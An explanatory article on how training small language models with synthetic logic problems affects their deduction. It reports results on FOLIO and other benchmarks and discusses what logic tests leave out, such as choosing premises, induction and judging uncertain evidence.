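Training on more varied problems can also teach language models assumptions that don't hold elsewhere. The description of a Kripke model lists every fact, so anything it leaves out is false. Language models trained on these problems applied the same assumption to FOLIO, where a missing fact is unknown. They recognised 12% of FOLIO's undetermined conclusions, compared with 24% for models trained without the extra problem types. In a larger training set, hiding some of the facts in the Kripke problems raised this figure from 14% to 32%.

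None of the mixtures fixed one basic failure. If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, removing one that every proof needs changes the correct answer to "undetermined." The models kept answering that the conclusion followed, even when Juran and colleagues reworded the problem. They also tested 201 groups of three problems: an original, a version with a needed premise missing, and a version with the conclusion negated. With the best mixture, the model answered all three correctly in only 34% of the groups. A model that checks whether the premises are sufficient should change its answer when a needed one is removed, so these models seem to have learned what a provable problem usually looks like instead.

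Training on written proofs did not transfer well either. Juran and colleagues counted how often Qwen3-0.6B gave the right answer and cited enough premises to establish it. After training on certified problems, it did so on 63% of new problems of the same kind, compared with 30% after training on forward-generated ones. On propositional problems, FLD×2, ProofWriter and ProverQA, neither version scored above 20%.

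These models are very small by the standards of late 2026 and were tested only on logic. Juran and colleagues leave open whether the same lessons apply to models that reason at length or learn from rewards. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the training method matters a lot.

### What deduction leaves out

In all these problems, the premises are already chosen and stated. In most other reasoning, choosing and stating them is a large part of the work. For example, even after training on FLD×2, the larger Llama got a question wrong about which feature is least critical for beavers building homes in ponds and streams: waterproof fur, webbed hind feet, sharp teeth or a flat tail. Morishita and colleagues give the teeth as the answer because of the question's emphasis on water, but a beaver without teeth could not cut wood. One can make a reasonable argument for each option, and the difficulty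 is deciding which considerations the question is about.

People also have to make a vague question precise before they can use logic to answer it. For example, before an engineer can prove that a bridge is safe, they have to decide which loads to consider and how much risk of collapse is acceptable.

Induction, or generalising from examples, is another gap. Morishita and colleagues point out that a learner who sees modus ponens only in sentences about the Earth could conclude that the rule applies only to such sentences. The examples fit both the narrow rule and the general one, so deduction from them cannot show which is right. Language models face this problem when they learn logic from examples, which is why FLD×2 uses a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.

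Uncertain evidence raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. If 1% of patients like this one have the disease, a positive result means a probability of

(.90 × .01) / (.90 × .01 + .09 × .99) ≈ 9%.

If 10% of them have it, the probability is about 53%. The calculation is deductive, but deciding whether the 1% or the 10% rate applies to this patient requires judging evidence.

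Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that examples like this one show how much deduction other kinds of reasoning involve. Once someone has fixed the starting probabilities, Bayesian updating follows from the axioms of probability. Similarly, once a statistician has chosen a type of model, a measure of error and the assumptions about the data, the prediction for a new case follows. The uncertainty is in the assumptions, as it is in any deduction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou mention philosophers who go further and hold that all reasoning is deductive, but they take no final position on this view.

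Their account of the structure is convincing, but a logic test still covers only part of the process. The test supplies the premises, so if all the uncertainty is in the premises, it leaves out the uncertain part.

Deduction is still worth testing separately. One invalid step can make a long calculation, a legal argument or a computer program fail, even when the starting point is well chosen. Software can also check deduction exactly, whereas experts may disagree about which premises a question needs or how much weight to give a piece of evidence.

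The benefit of better deduction depends on how often a model fails for other reasons. If a model picks suitable premises 60% of the time and reasons correctly from them 95% of the time, it succeeds on 57% of tasks. Perfect deduction would raise that only to 60%. If the two rates were swapped, perfect deduction would raise the success rate from 57% to 95%.
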